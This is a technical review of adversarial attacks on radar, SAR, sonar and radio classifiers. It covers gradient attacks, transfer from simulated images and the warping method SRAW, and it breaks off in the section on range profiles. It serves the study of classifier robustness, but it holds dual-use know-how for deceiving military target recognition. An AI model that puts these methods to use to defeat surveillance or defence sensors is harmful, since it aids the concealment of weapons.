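# Adversarial Examples Against Radar, SAR, Sonar and Radio-Frequency Classifiers

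## Sensors, classifiers and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually by a small amount, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and reported that imperceptible changes to an image could change a neural network's answer more or less at will. The best-developed research still concerns photographs, but neural networks that label vehicles in radar images, ships in underwater recordings and transmitters in radio signals have the same weakness. A military might exploit it because a tank that an opponent's software labels as a truck may escape attention.

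An adversarial perturbation is a change to a classifier's input that is computed from a model, is small or otherwise constrained, and makes the classifier err. An opponent can place objects on the ground, transmit a signal or make a noise in the water, but cannot directly edit the data that the victim's own sensor, electronics and software produce from the result. A perturbation is therefore physically realizable only if objects, transmitters or sound sources can produce it without access to the victim's data. Many perturbations work in software, but for most of them it is an open question whether they would still work through a real sensor.

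### What each classifier receives

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces a picture-like image of the ground. A radar on an aircraft or satellite sends out microwave pulses as it moves and records the echoes at successive points along its flight path. A processor combines the echoes in phase, which gives the image the sharpness of a much longer antenna. The method works at night and through cloud and smoke, and it is no longer rare. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) counts 48 satellites at ICEYE and 7 at Capella Space as of June 2025. Each pixel holds the strength of the echo from one patch of ground. Metal edges and corners appear as bright points, called scattering centres, and their pattern changes with the aspect angle, the direction from which the radar views the target. Automatic target recognition (SAR ATR) means identifying the vehicle in such an image. Surveillance forces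 want it because they collect more imagery than analysts can read in time.

A radar that has no time to form an image can still record a range profile, which is the strength of a target's echo at each distance along the line of sight. An aircraft or ship appears as a row of peaks, one for each strongly reflecting part, and the classifier identifies the type from these peaks. Classifiers can also use movement, which raises the frequency of an echo when the reflecting part approaches the radar and lowers it when the part recedes. Spinning rotors and swinging legs therefore spread the echo over a band of frequencies, and a micro-Doppler spectrogram plots this spread over time. Air defence units would use it to tell a small drone from a bird, and ground surveillance radars to tell a walking person from a vehicle.

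Some sensors receive signals without transmitting any. An electronic-warfare receiver picks up pulses from other people's radars and reduces each one to a few descriptors, such as carrier frequency, pulse width, arrival time and direction. A classifier uses these descriptors, or the raw pulse, to infer which type of radar is transmitting and therefore what ship, aircraft or missile battery may be nearby. Communications receivers store I/Q samples, pairs of numbers that record a signal's amplitude and phase at each instant. Modulation recognition uses these samples to infer how the transmitter encodes its data, which helps an intelligence unit sort unknown signals. RF fingerprinting uses them to look for small hardware flaws that distinguish one transmitter from others of the same model.

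Water absorbs radio waves quickly, so sensing below the surface relies on sound. Aubard, Madureira and colleagues (2024), in *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics*, distinguish passive sonar, which emits nothing and so suits covert surveillance, from active sonar, which sends out pulses and times their return. Passive sonar classifiers identify a vessel, usually from a spectrogram of its noise, in which engines and propellers leave steady lines. Side-scan sonar, an active type mounted on an underwater vehicle, builds a detailed image of the seabed on both sides, and navies search these images for mines. Aubard and colleagues list several things that degrade sonar data: noise from the vehicle itself, echoes off the surface and the bottom, other sonars, marine life, and the grain (speckle) that sonar images share with SAR.

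The signal from an antenna or hydrophone always goes through processing, such as filtering, conversion to frequencies, focusing and rescaling, before it reaches the neural network. A physical perturbation has to pass through all of these steps, while one that a researcher adds to the finished input skips them.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

A classifier turns an input *x* into a score for each class, and the highest score decides the label. During training, a loss function *L* measures how badly the scores fit the correct label *y*, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights *θ* to bring the loss down. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to push the loss up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

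$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

where *δ* is the perturbation and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make. For photographs, *S* is commonly every change that moves no pixel by more than some amount *ε*. For a radio transmission a limit on power makes more sense, and for SAR one might allow only the echoes that a few metal reflectors could return. A good deal of the disagreement between studies comes down to what they put in *S*.

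The cheapest way to attack the problem is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for every number in the input, the direction in which a nudge raises the loss. FGSM nudges every number by the same *ε* in that direction, once:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

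Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why such a crude step works. Suppose the model multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight of average size *m* and adds up the results. Changing every input by *ε* in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by *εmn*, which grows with the number of inputs even though each change stays tiny. Random noise of the same amplitude has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have equal size, it typically shifts the total by only *εm√n*. A radio sample of 128 I/Q pairs contains 256 numbers, so in this idealised case the aligned perturbation is 16 times as effective, and noise would need 256 times the power (about 24 dB more) to match it. Real networks are not linear, so this ratio is not a prediction for any of them, but it illustrates why a computed signal might fool a classifier when noise of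 equal power cannot.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step, usually with a smaller step size *α*, and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Π is a projection that moves the result back into the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better solutions than PGD does. This evidence comes from small images of digits and everyday objects, and it is the main reason PGD became the standard test of a defence.

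FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and maximise the damage. The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turns this round and looks for the smallest change that does the job:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

Here *f* is a function that drops to zero or below exactly when the classifier outputs the label the attacker wants, and *c* is a constant that the attack tunes by repeated search. The attack takes much longer than FGSM but finds much smaller perturbations. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it every time. Because a low success rate can reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack, later work on defences emphasises adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face.

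All three methods compute a fresh perturbation for each input. That suits someone who holds the input already. It suits a transmitter in the field much less, because the signal to be disturbed has not arrived yet. A universal perturbation avoids the difficulty by being one fixed change *v* for many inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, set two conditions, that *v* stays below a size limit *ξ* and that it changes the answer of the classifier *k* with at least some chosen probability *r*:

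$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \Pr_{x}\big[k(x+v) \ne k(x)\big] \ge r$$

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 photographs to compute perturbations that could each be applied to many images, then tested them on 50,000 other photographs. Depending on the network, a single perturbation changed between 78% and 94% of the labels. They call this share the fooling rate. It includes images that the network had already misclassified if their labels change, even to the correct ones. Other studies count only inputs that the classifier originally got right, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

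### How small is small

The double bars in these formulas denote a norm, which measures the size of a change. Three norms are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, the L2 norm is the change's Euclidean length, and the L0 norm counts how many numbers changed. Carlini and Wagner present them as rough approximations of what a human eye would notice, and concede that none is perfect.

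For radio and sonar signals the L2 norm has a physical meaning as well, since its square is the energy of the perturbation. Studies therefore often give the strength of an attack as a signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR), the signal's power divided by the perturbation's power, in decibels:

$$\text{SPR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{perturbation}}}$$

An SPR of 10 dB means that the perturbation has one tenth of the signal's power. Because amplitude is proportional to the square root of power, its amplitude is √0.1, or about 32%, of the signal's. At 20 dB the perturbation has 1% of the signal's power and 10% of its amplitude, and at 0 dB the two are equally strong. A higher SPR therefore means a weaker perturbation relative to the signal. Some authors state the perturbation's power relative to the background noise instead. If a signal is 10 dB above the noise and the perturbation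 is as strong as the noise, the SPR is again 10 dB. It also matters where the power is measured, because a perturbation that is 10 dB below the signal at the victim's antenna may have left the attacker's antenna at a very different level.

The norms fit SAR less well because a reflector on the ground does not change separate pixels by a fixed amount. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* that the way the radar forms the image smears the reflector's response into neighbouring pixels, and that this response looks nothing like the fine-grained pattern FGSM produces. They therefore describe perturbations through a scattering-centre model.

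Invisibility to the human eye matters less for these attacks than for attacks on photographs, where a person who glances at the picture should notice nothing. Few people can read a SAR image at a glance. According to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), only a well-trained and experienced eye can pick out the subtle differences between targets, and Lemeire and colleagues conclude that the attacker has less need of visual subtlety. Hardly anyone looks at raw I/Q samples. Very small perturbations can even be a disadvantage, since Peng and colleagues note that perturbations with a tight size limit are sensitive to random noise, filtering and denoising, all of which occur in an ordinary processing chain. Concealment still matters in other ways, because an optical camera can show a metal reflector next to a tank and a direction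 finder can locate a transmitter. The useful limits on these attacks are therefore power, hardware and geometry, more than what the eye can see.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A targeted attack tries to make the classifier output a particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A high untargeted fooling rate may overstate what an attacker gains. For example, if a classifier mistakes a T-72 tank for a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the untargeted attack counts as a success, but the operator still sees a hostile armoured vehicle on the screen.

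In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the victim model, including its weights, and can compute exact gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes this in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as a very strong assumption that is mainly useful for testing the worst case. A black-box attack works without access to the model's internals. NIST places grey-box attacks between the two. In these, the attacker may, for example, know the architecture but not the weights, or have data that resembles the training data.

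In black-box attacks on commercial image services, the attacker usually submits inputs, records the returned labels and trains a surrogate model to imitate them. The attacker then computes perturbations on the surrogate and relies on transfer, which occurs when a perturbation produced on one model also succeeds against another. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports that 2,000 queries were enough to train the surrogate. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) uses a more query-efficient version and reports misclassification rates of 96% on a model hosted by Amazon and 89% on one hosted by Google after 800 queries.

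An attacker cannot see the labels a hostile radar's classifier assigns, so they have to train a surrogate on their own data and hope that perturbations that fool it also fool the radar. Perturbations commonly transfer between networks. The universal perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on VGG-19 fooled each of the five other networks they tried on more than half of the images. However, all six networks were trained on the same photographs. An attacker's radar data would differ from the victim's in sensor, terrain and viewing angle, and Lemeire and colleagues warn that such a mismatch may weaken transfer. Many experiments described as black-box train both surrogate and victim on the same public dataset, which is closer to grey-box in NIST's terms.

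### Jamming, false echoes and decoys

Armed forces deceived radar and sonar long before anyone trained a neural network on their output. Noise jamming masks the echo or message with interference. A repeater jammer records a radar's pulse and sends it back after a delay, so a target seems to appear at a distance where there is none. A decoy, such as an inflatable tank with a metallic coating, returns an echo much like that of the real object. None of these methods depends on the errors of a learned model. A jammed receiver loses the signal whatever software processes its output, and a good decoy would mislead a human analyst too.

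An adversarial perturbation exploits the decision boundaries of a particular classifier or a family of similar ones. In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) explicitly distinguish such attacks from conventional jamming, because the attacker designs the transmitted signal to change the classifier's decision instead of simply adding random noise.

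Adversarial attacks can be hard to distinguish from conventional jamming and decoys because they can use the same hardware. Corner reflectors, metal plates joined at right angles that return a strong echo, have long served as decoys and as passive jamming, which degrades a radar's performance by reflecting or absorbing its waves. They are also the usual tool in proposed adversarial attacks on SAR. If five reflectors around a tank change its label, the classifier may have a subtle flaw, or the tank may have become hard to recognise. An experiment can separate these explanations only if it includes a control, either the same reflectors in random positions or noise of the same power as the computed signal.

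### Four levels of test

Experiments in this field differ enormously in how much of the real sensor they include.

| Level of test | What the experimenters do | What remains untested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital-input | Edit the stored image or signal directly in software | Whether any object or transmission could cause the edit |
| Simulated-physics | Compute how a real object or transmission would change the sensor's data | Everything the simulation omits, such as misplaced reflectors or bad timing |
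| Hardware | Emit, reflect or record the perturbation with real equipment, usually in a laboratory | Realistic range, movement, weather and unknown processing |
| Field | Run the attack at realistic range and in realistic conditions against a complete sensor and classifier | Other places and days, and an opponent who changes the classifier |

Perturbations are harder to deliver over a radio channel than to add directly to the receiver's data. Early attacks on modulation recognisers added them directly, which Kim and colleagues call the best case for the attacker. When they simulated the channel between attacker and receiver, an attack designed to ignore it failed. Even their white-box attack assumes that the attacker's signal arrives in sync with the transmitter's.

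SAR papers routinely use "physical adversarial attacks" to mean attacks whose parameters correspond to physical objects in a simulation. Lemeire and colleagues also use the phrase, but state that nobody has published a validated test with a real radar in flight. Some studies use a physical model only to make the edited image look plausible and never specify an object that would produce it, so they are still digital-input tests.

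### The public datasets

Most of the evidence on SAR rests on one dataset, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) describes it as containing more than 8,000 images of ten classes of target, with each image 128 by 128 pixels at a resolution of 0.3 metres. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduces a newer dataset, estimates that more than half of all SAR ATR studies still depend on MSTAR.

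MSTAR's best-known fault is that images of the same vehicle tend to share the same ground in the training and test sets, so a network can score well by recognising the background. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) notes that recognition rates can stay high even with the target absent. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) collects measurements of this effect. In one experiment, a network that learned from background alone reached over 40% accuracy, where guessing among ten classes would give about 10%. In another, removing the background cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, nearly as low as the 27% that remained after the experimenters masked the vehicle. A perturbation that succeeds by altering the grass next to a tank may therefore be exploiting a quirk of MSTAR that no operational system shares. *Discovering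 and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) adds that MSTAR is too small to represent how targets and backgrounds vary with imaging conditions. Results are also hard to compare between papers because, according to the 2020 survey, researchers crop the images differently and use different test protocols.

SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment), from 2019, pairs real SAR images with simulated ones of the same vehicle from the same angle, which helps test whether a model or an attack developed on simulated data also works on measured data. It is smaller than MSTAR. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) lists 806 training pairs and 539 test pairs in ten classes, five of which come from MSTAR over a narrower range of angles. ATRNet-STAR is the most serious attempt to replace MSTAR. According to *SAR-GTR* (2025), it covers 40 vehicle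 models in five scenes and is ten times the size of MSTAR, but the vehicles are mostly civilian.

The radio equivalent of MSTAR is RadioML, especially its 2016 release, RML2016.10a. Kim and colleagues, who use this release, report that it contains 220,000 samples of 128 I/Q pairs each, covering eleven modulation types. Software generated all the signals and simulated the radio channel, so the dataset contains no real transmitters and is useless for work on RF fingerprints. The signal-to-noise ratio ranges from −20 to +18 dB. At the lowest ratios, a classifier does little better than guessing even without an attack, so an attack's success rate means little without the noise level.

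ShipsEar, released in 2016, serves the same purpose for passive sonar. It holds 90 recordings of 11 types of vessel, from fishing boats to ocean liners but no warships or submarines, made in and around the port of Vigo in north-western Spain in 2012 and 2013. Ninety recordings are very few for training a neural network, and researchers usually cut them into segments of a few seconds. If segments of one recording end up in both the training and the test set, the network can recognise the recording instead of the type of ship, much as a network trained on MSTAR recognises the field. Aubard and colleagues name the shortage of open sonar data as one of the main obstacles to judging whether any of these classifiers is robust.

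## Software attacks on SAR images

The first attacks on SAR classifiers used methods made for photographs. Huang and colleagues (2020) applied FGSM and a repeated version of it to SAR images, and *Fast sparse adversarial attack for synthetic aperture radar target recognition* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) credits them with proving that SAR images are vulnerable. Li and colleagues (2021) studied convolutional networks, then the usual design for image recognition. According to *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* (Chen, 2022), they overlaid perturbations on images that the radar had already returned, and the networks misclassified tanks and other military units. Like almost every experiment in this section, this was a digital-input test. Carlini and Wagner's attack runs a long search for every image, so Du and colleagues (2022) developed a faster variant called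 Fast C&W.

More recent comparisons show how well the borrowed methods work. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran white-box attacks on eight networks with MSTAR images and measured the fooling rate, which is the share of correctly classified test images that the attack turns into errors. FGSM averaged 70%, PGD 73% and the Carlini-Wagner attack 70%. The image-quality score for FGSM corresponds to a typical change of about 7 grey levels out of 255. In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) set a limit of 16 grey levels, and white-box PGD fooled ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on 99.6% of the images. They also tried random noise on eleven networks as a control. It caused errors on less than 0.2% of the images on average, so the networks are not fragile to just any disturbance of this kind.

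Chen, Xu and colleagues (2021), who studied remote-sensing images more broadly, were among the first to notice that the wrong answers are not spread evenly over the classes. Peng and colleagues (2022) found that the attacked networks mostly mistook each MSTAR class for only two to five others. For example, most attacks on images of the D7 bulldozer caused it to be classified as the ZIL-131 truck, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun or the T-62 tank, regardless of the attack or network. The confusion between classes was also roughly symmetric. Peng and colleagues attribute the pattern to the data, and ultimately to the vehicles themselves, more than to any one network or attack. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer can therefore predict fairly well which ones are likely, but one who wants a tank to look harmless needs a harmless class among those that the tank is usually mistaken for.

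### Speckle and sparse attacks

Later attacks take more account of how SAR images differ from photographs, including their speckle, the grain that appears when echoes from many small scatterers in the same patch of ground reinforce or cancel each other. Two images of the same vehicle can have different speckle, so a perturbation fitted to the grain of one may not work on the other. Peng and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in which manipulating the speckle made attacks transfer better between networks. In *Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification*, Kim, Han and colleagues divide the image into target, radar shadow and speckle, and note that recent black-box attacks concentrate the perturbation on the target.

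SAR images are also sparse: a few bright pixels carry much of the information about the vehicle. A sparse attack changes only a handful of pixels, which might seem closer to something an attacker could arrange on the ground. Earlier versions searched for these pixels afresh for every image. Wan and colleagues instead train a generator network to produce the perturbation in a single pass. One of its two output branches sets how strongly each pixel should change, and the other chooses which pixels to change by comparing a score for each with a threshold. The training loss is the sum of penalties for correct classification, the overall size of the change, and the number of changed pixels.

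The generator changed fewer than 8 of the 16,384 pixels in an MSTAR image, while the four older sparse attacks in the comparison needed to change at least about 25 (0.15%). Before the attack, five networks classified between 96% and 99% of the test images correctly. Afterwards, each classified less than 13% correctly, and GoogLeNet classified 4.6% correctly. (These figures are the share of all test images given their true label, whether or not the network had classified them correctly before the attack, so they differ slightly from Zhang and colleagues' measure.) Computing a perturbation took less than 0.0025 seconds, compared with 0.097 seconds for the fastest older method.

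Wan and colleagues argue that the attack is physically feasible because someone could put absorbing or strongly reflecting material around the target, but their experiment does not establish this. The generator can change each pixel independently, whereas a real reflector spreads its response over neighbouring pixels, and the training loss does not penalise patterns that no object could produce. The generator also needs the victim model's gradients during training, and Wan and colleagues leave the black-box case to future work.

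### Warping the image

Zhang and colleagues' heatmaps of what influences a network's decision show more weight on the ground than on the vehicle. Their attack, Space-Reweighted Adversarial Warping (SRAW), is meant to exploit this reliance on the background. It moves parts of the image slightly instead of adding to the pixel values, and it can move the ground more than the vehicle.

The attack begins by dividing the image into a grid of three by three cells and placing a control point at the centre of each. The middle cell should contain the vehicle and the eight others the ground. Shifting the control points by a set of offsets *ξ* defines a warp of the whole image. To fill in the movement between the points, SRAW uses a thin-plate spline, which behaves like a thin metal sheet bent through fixed positions. The new horizontal coordinate of a pixel at (*u*, *v*) is

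$$g(u,v) = a_1 + a_u u + a_v v + \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\, U\big(\|P_i-(u,v)\|\big), \qquad U(r)=r^2\ln r$$

where the *P*ᵢ are the control points. The first three terms shift, stretch or shear the whole image, and the sum adds smooth local bending. Solving a set of linear equations gives the coefficients *a* and *w* that carry every control point to its new position. A second function of the same form gives the vertical coordinate, and interpolation then produces the warped image *T*(*x*, *ξ*).

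SRAW now looks for the offsets that raise the classifier's loss most:

$$\max_{\xi}\; L\big(f(T(x,\xi)),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\xi_{\text{vehicle}}\|\le r_{\text{vehicle}},\;\; \|\xi_{\text{ground}}\|\le r_{\text{ground}}$$

The attack allows more movement on the ground than on the vehicle. In each round, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the position of each control point, averages this gradient over several warped copies to reduce noise, and adds in the direction of earlier rounds. It then moves the points a step and pulls back any that have passed their limit. This is PGD with a different set of permitted changes. An ordinary attack on a 128-by-128 image can adjust 16,384 pixel values, whereas SRAW adjusts 18 numbers, two coordinates for each control point.

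Even so, SRAW fooled the eight networks on 78.6% of the images on average, from 70.6% for ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) to 85.9% for Swin (a transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate). The best of the eight competing attacks averaged 74.1%. The lead is small, and the competing attacks were probably not run with the best settings, because PGD did worse than single-step FGSM on three of the eight networks. PGD repeats the FGSM step within the same limit, which should normally make the attack stronger.

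As a defence, JPEG compression cut PGD's fooling rate on ResNet from 79% to 46%, but SRAW's only from 82% to 79%. JPEG discards fine detail, and SRAW's smooth displacement contains little of it. Adversarial training on PGD examples reduced PGD's rate to 48% and SRAW's to 63%, which is unsurprising because the network had trained against added noise, not warps. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image, left SRAW's rate at 80%. None of the three defences was designed to counter warping.

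Zhang and colleagues also report that SRAW's images look more like the originals than its competitors' images do. On structural similarity (SSIM), where identical images score 1, SRAW scored 0.57 and the others between 0.44 and 0.56, so even SRAW's changes are visible. On LPIPS, which measures the distance between two images in a neural network's internal features and is zero for identical images, SRAW scored 0.29 and the next best 0.34.

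Reliance on the background may not fully explain the attack's success. The fooling rate generally rose when Zhang and colleagues loosened the limits on distorting the vehicle and the ground, so distorting the vehicle probably contributes too. They report no control with random warps of the same size. A network trained only on neatly centred vehicles might misclassify images with many small displacements even if those were random, in which case the optimisation would matter less than it appears to. They concede that the warp remains difficult to produce physically, and suggest deceptive jamming as a possible way to do it.

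### Misleading effect against fidelity

A stronger perturbation fools more networks but is easier to notice. Su, Quan and Cai (2025), in *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR*, treat this trade-off as an optimisation problem, minimising both the victim network's accuracy and LPIPS, a measure of how different the altered image looks from the original. Their attack computes each perturbation on an ensemble of surrogate models and on transformed copies of the image, so that it depends less on any one network. When the attack ignored appearance, it reduced the victims' average accuracy to 9.0%, slightly below chance.

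A search algorithm then finds a set of compromises in which neither goal can be improved without harming the other. To choose among them, Su and colleagues train an object detector, YOLOv10, to spot perturbations, which is a more sensible test for SAR images than human inspection. They choose the point at which the detector starts to detect the perturbations, where the victim model's accuracy is 28.8% and LPIPS is 0.407.

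The optimal attack strength depends on the detector, though. When Su and colleagues use an older detector, Faster R-CNN, the attack can be almost 50% stronger before it is detected, and accuracy falls to 12.4%. With a third detector, DETR, accuracy is 25.2%. They also report accuracies between 19.9% and 28.8% under six defence strategies and call the attack robust on that basis. However, the perturbation strength differs between defences, so the figures do not show that a single fixed perturbation would remain effective against all six.

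The study separates its data more strictly than usual, splitting MSTAR into two halves of about 2,780 images, one for the attacker and one for the victim, so the surrogates never train on the victim's images. Both halves still contain the same vehicles, imaged by the same radar.

### Transfer from simulated images

A white-box result is of limited use against an opponent who keeps the classifier secret. *TAN* (2023) describes itself as the first systematic evaluation of how attacks transfer between SAR ATR models, and suggests that networks trained for the same task may share weaknesses. It also trains a generator that computes transferable perturbations in real time. *MAS-PD* adapts transfer attacks to vision transformers. It ignores the gradient through the attention mechanism, which relates image patches to one another, and randomly drops patches in each round so that the perturbation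 does not depend on only a few.

Peng and colleagues (2024) drop the usual assumption that the attacker can train a surrogate on the victim's measured images. Instead, the attacker uses knowledge of their own vehicles. Given the shape of a tank and estimates of the radar's frequency, resolution and viewing angle, the attacker could simulate what the radar would see. For a satellite, the viewing angle follows from its orbit. The attacker trains a surrogate on simulated images only, computes a perturbation for one of them, and hopes that it also works on the real image. The paper calls this the synthetic-to-measured setting.

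SAMPLE contains 1,345 pairs of measured and simulated images, so it can be used to test whether attacks developed on simulated images work on measured ones. Peng and colleagues trained eleven victim models on the measured images and three surrogate models on the simulated ones. They added each perturbation, limited to 16 grey levels out of 255, to the matching measured image. They then calculated the fooling rate, the share of all measured images that the victim misclassified. With a ResNet-18 surrogate, PGD's average fooling rate was 51.9% when the surrogate was trained on measured images and 25.0% when it was trained on simulated ones. For the best of the six attacks they compared, the rate fell from about 80% to about 40%.

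Their remedy is the transferability estimation attack (TEA), which improves the surrogate before the attack begins. A perturbation transfers well when the surrogate's gradient on the simulated image points in roughly the same direction as the victim's gradient on the real image. The attacker cannot measure this agreement, so TEA estimates it with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla L^{*}(x+n),\,\nabla L^{*}(x)\big) + \cos\big(\nabla L^{*}(x),\,\nabla L(x)\big)\Big]$$

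Here *x* is a simulated image, *n* is random noise, *L* is the loss of the original surrogate and *L*\* is the loss of the modified one. Each cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The first term is high if the gradient hardly changes when noise is added to the image. The noisy copy stands in for the real image, which is unknown. The second term keeps the modified surrogate close to the original, which already slightly resembles the victim because both were trained on the same vehicles.

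TEA first retrains the surrogate so that it classifies simulated images correctly and also scores well on the first term. It then freezes the weights and adjusts the smoothness of the activation functions and the influence of the residual blocks to raise the whole estimate. Neither stage uses the victim or any measured image. Peng and colleagues checked the estimate on 100 variants of the surrogate and found that its correlation with the true fooling rate was 0.85 before the retraining and 0.94 after it.

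The table gives the average fooling rates of PGD against the victims.

| Surrogate | Trained on measured images | Trained on simulated images | Simulated images, with TEA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 47.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 49.6% | 17.6% | 46.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 53.4% | 39.0% | 52.7% |

TEA nearly closes the gap for PGD, but PGD is a weak transfer attack. The best attack with measured images still reached about 80%, while the best combination with TEA reached about 58%. Results also varied widely around these averages, depending on the victim. The ConvNeXt surrogate with TEA fooled a ConvNeXt victim on 89% of the images but a ResNet-18 on only 24%. Its average over the eight victims other than ConvNeXt and the two transformers is about 40%. An attacker who does not know which network the opponent uses would not know which rate to expect.

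A more realistic simulation or a more accurate surrogate does not necessarily make a better attack. Adding noise to the ResNet-18 surrogate's training data raised its accuracy on the measured images from 66% to 91% but lowered its fooling rate from 25% to 18%. The full TEA surrogate recognised only 47% of the measured images but fooled the victims 45% of the time, averaged over five runs. Similarly, in another of Peng and colleagues' tests, adding speckle to the simulated images or blurring them made little difference. Training the surrogate and victim on different random subsets of the images did reduce transfer.

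*Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems’ Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* (2025) studies the same setting and adds a stage between the retraining and the change of architecture. This stage generates a more uniform set of substitute images and trains the surrogate on them with a loss that smooths its decision boundaries. The paper reports better transfer than earlier methods across several attack algorithms.

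The synthetic-to-measured setting makes more realistic assumptions than the usual one about what the attacker knows, but Peng and colleagues still add the perturbation directly to the victim's image. The one-to-one pairing of synthetic and measured images also gives the attacker the exact viewing angle and alignment. Because SAMPLE is so small, they trained the victim models on all 1,345 measured images and then attacked those same images. Fooling rates on images outside the training set could be quite different, and would probably be higher.

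### MSTAR as a test of robustness

MSTAR is an easy test of recognition and a poor test of robustness, largely because its training and test images are so similar. In the standard split, which Wan and colleagues use, the training images show the vehicles from 17 degrees above the horizontal and the test images from 15 degrees. Zhang and colleagues instead divide the images at random, so neighbouring views of the same vehicle can fall on both sides. Networks reach 96% accuracy or more on either split, but this is weak evidence of how they would perform with a different radar, in a different field or on a tank with its hatches open. A network trained on more varied data might resist perturbations tuned to these networks, or it might have other weaknesses.

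Reliance on the background can lower fooling rates as well as raise them. A network that makes little use of the vehicle may seem robust to an attack that changes only the vehicle, which Zhang and colleagues call negative robustness. A low fooling rate on MSTAR can therefore be as misleading as a high one. An experiment would have to repeat the attack on several backgrounds to show whether reliance on the background had affected the rate.

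MSTAR's centred crops also help the attacker. Every image has one vehicle in the middle, and SRAW's grid relies on this. An operational system must first find the vehicle in a much larger scene and cut out its own crop. The attacker cannot know exactly where the crop's edges will fall, and a perturbation aligned with the vehicle pixel by pixel may fail if the crop shifts by a few pixels.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the attacker can edit the victim's stored images. Anyone with that access could delete the tank or paste in a truck, and would need a subtle perturbation only to escape later checks. The fooling rates are better read as measurements of how sensitive the classifiers are to small perturbations. They do not set an upper limit on the success rate of physical attacks, because a metal reflector can brighten a few pixels by far more than 16 grey levels.

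## Software attacks on range profiles and micro-Doppler signatures

A range profile takes far fewer pulses and much less processing than a SAR image. *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures*, a review by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), points out that this should make a physical attack simpler, because the attacker does not have to account for steps such as motion compensation. Even so, far fewer papers cover attacks on range profiles than attacks on SAR or modulation recognition. The review lists fourteen attacks on two-dimensional radar images and only four on range profiles, three of which used data from the same three aircraft. Micro-Doppler classifiers have had no more attention, apart from a few hardware experiments with millimetre-wave radars.

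### How a range profile forms

To resolve fine detail in range, a radar transmits a pulse that covers a wide band of frequencies. The receiver then slides a stored copy of the pulse along the incoming signal and measures how well the two match at each delay. Engineers call this matched filtering or pulse compression:

$$y[n] = \sum_k x[k]\, s^*[k-n]$$

Here *x* is the received signal, *s* is the transmitted pulse and the asterisk denotes the complex conjugate. Every reflecting point on the target adds a delayed copy of the pulse to *x*, and the filter squeezes each copy into a narrow peak. The range profile is the magnitude of *y*, with one number per range cell. The length of a cell depends on the bandwidth *B* and the speed of light *c*:

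$$\Delta R = \frac{c}{2B}$$

The factor of 2 accounts for the pulse travelling out and back. A bandwidth of 1 GHz gives range cells of 15 cm, while a 20 MHz Wi-Fi channel gives cells of 7.5 metres, which are too long to distinguish parts of a person's body.

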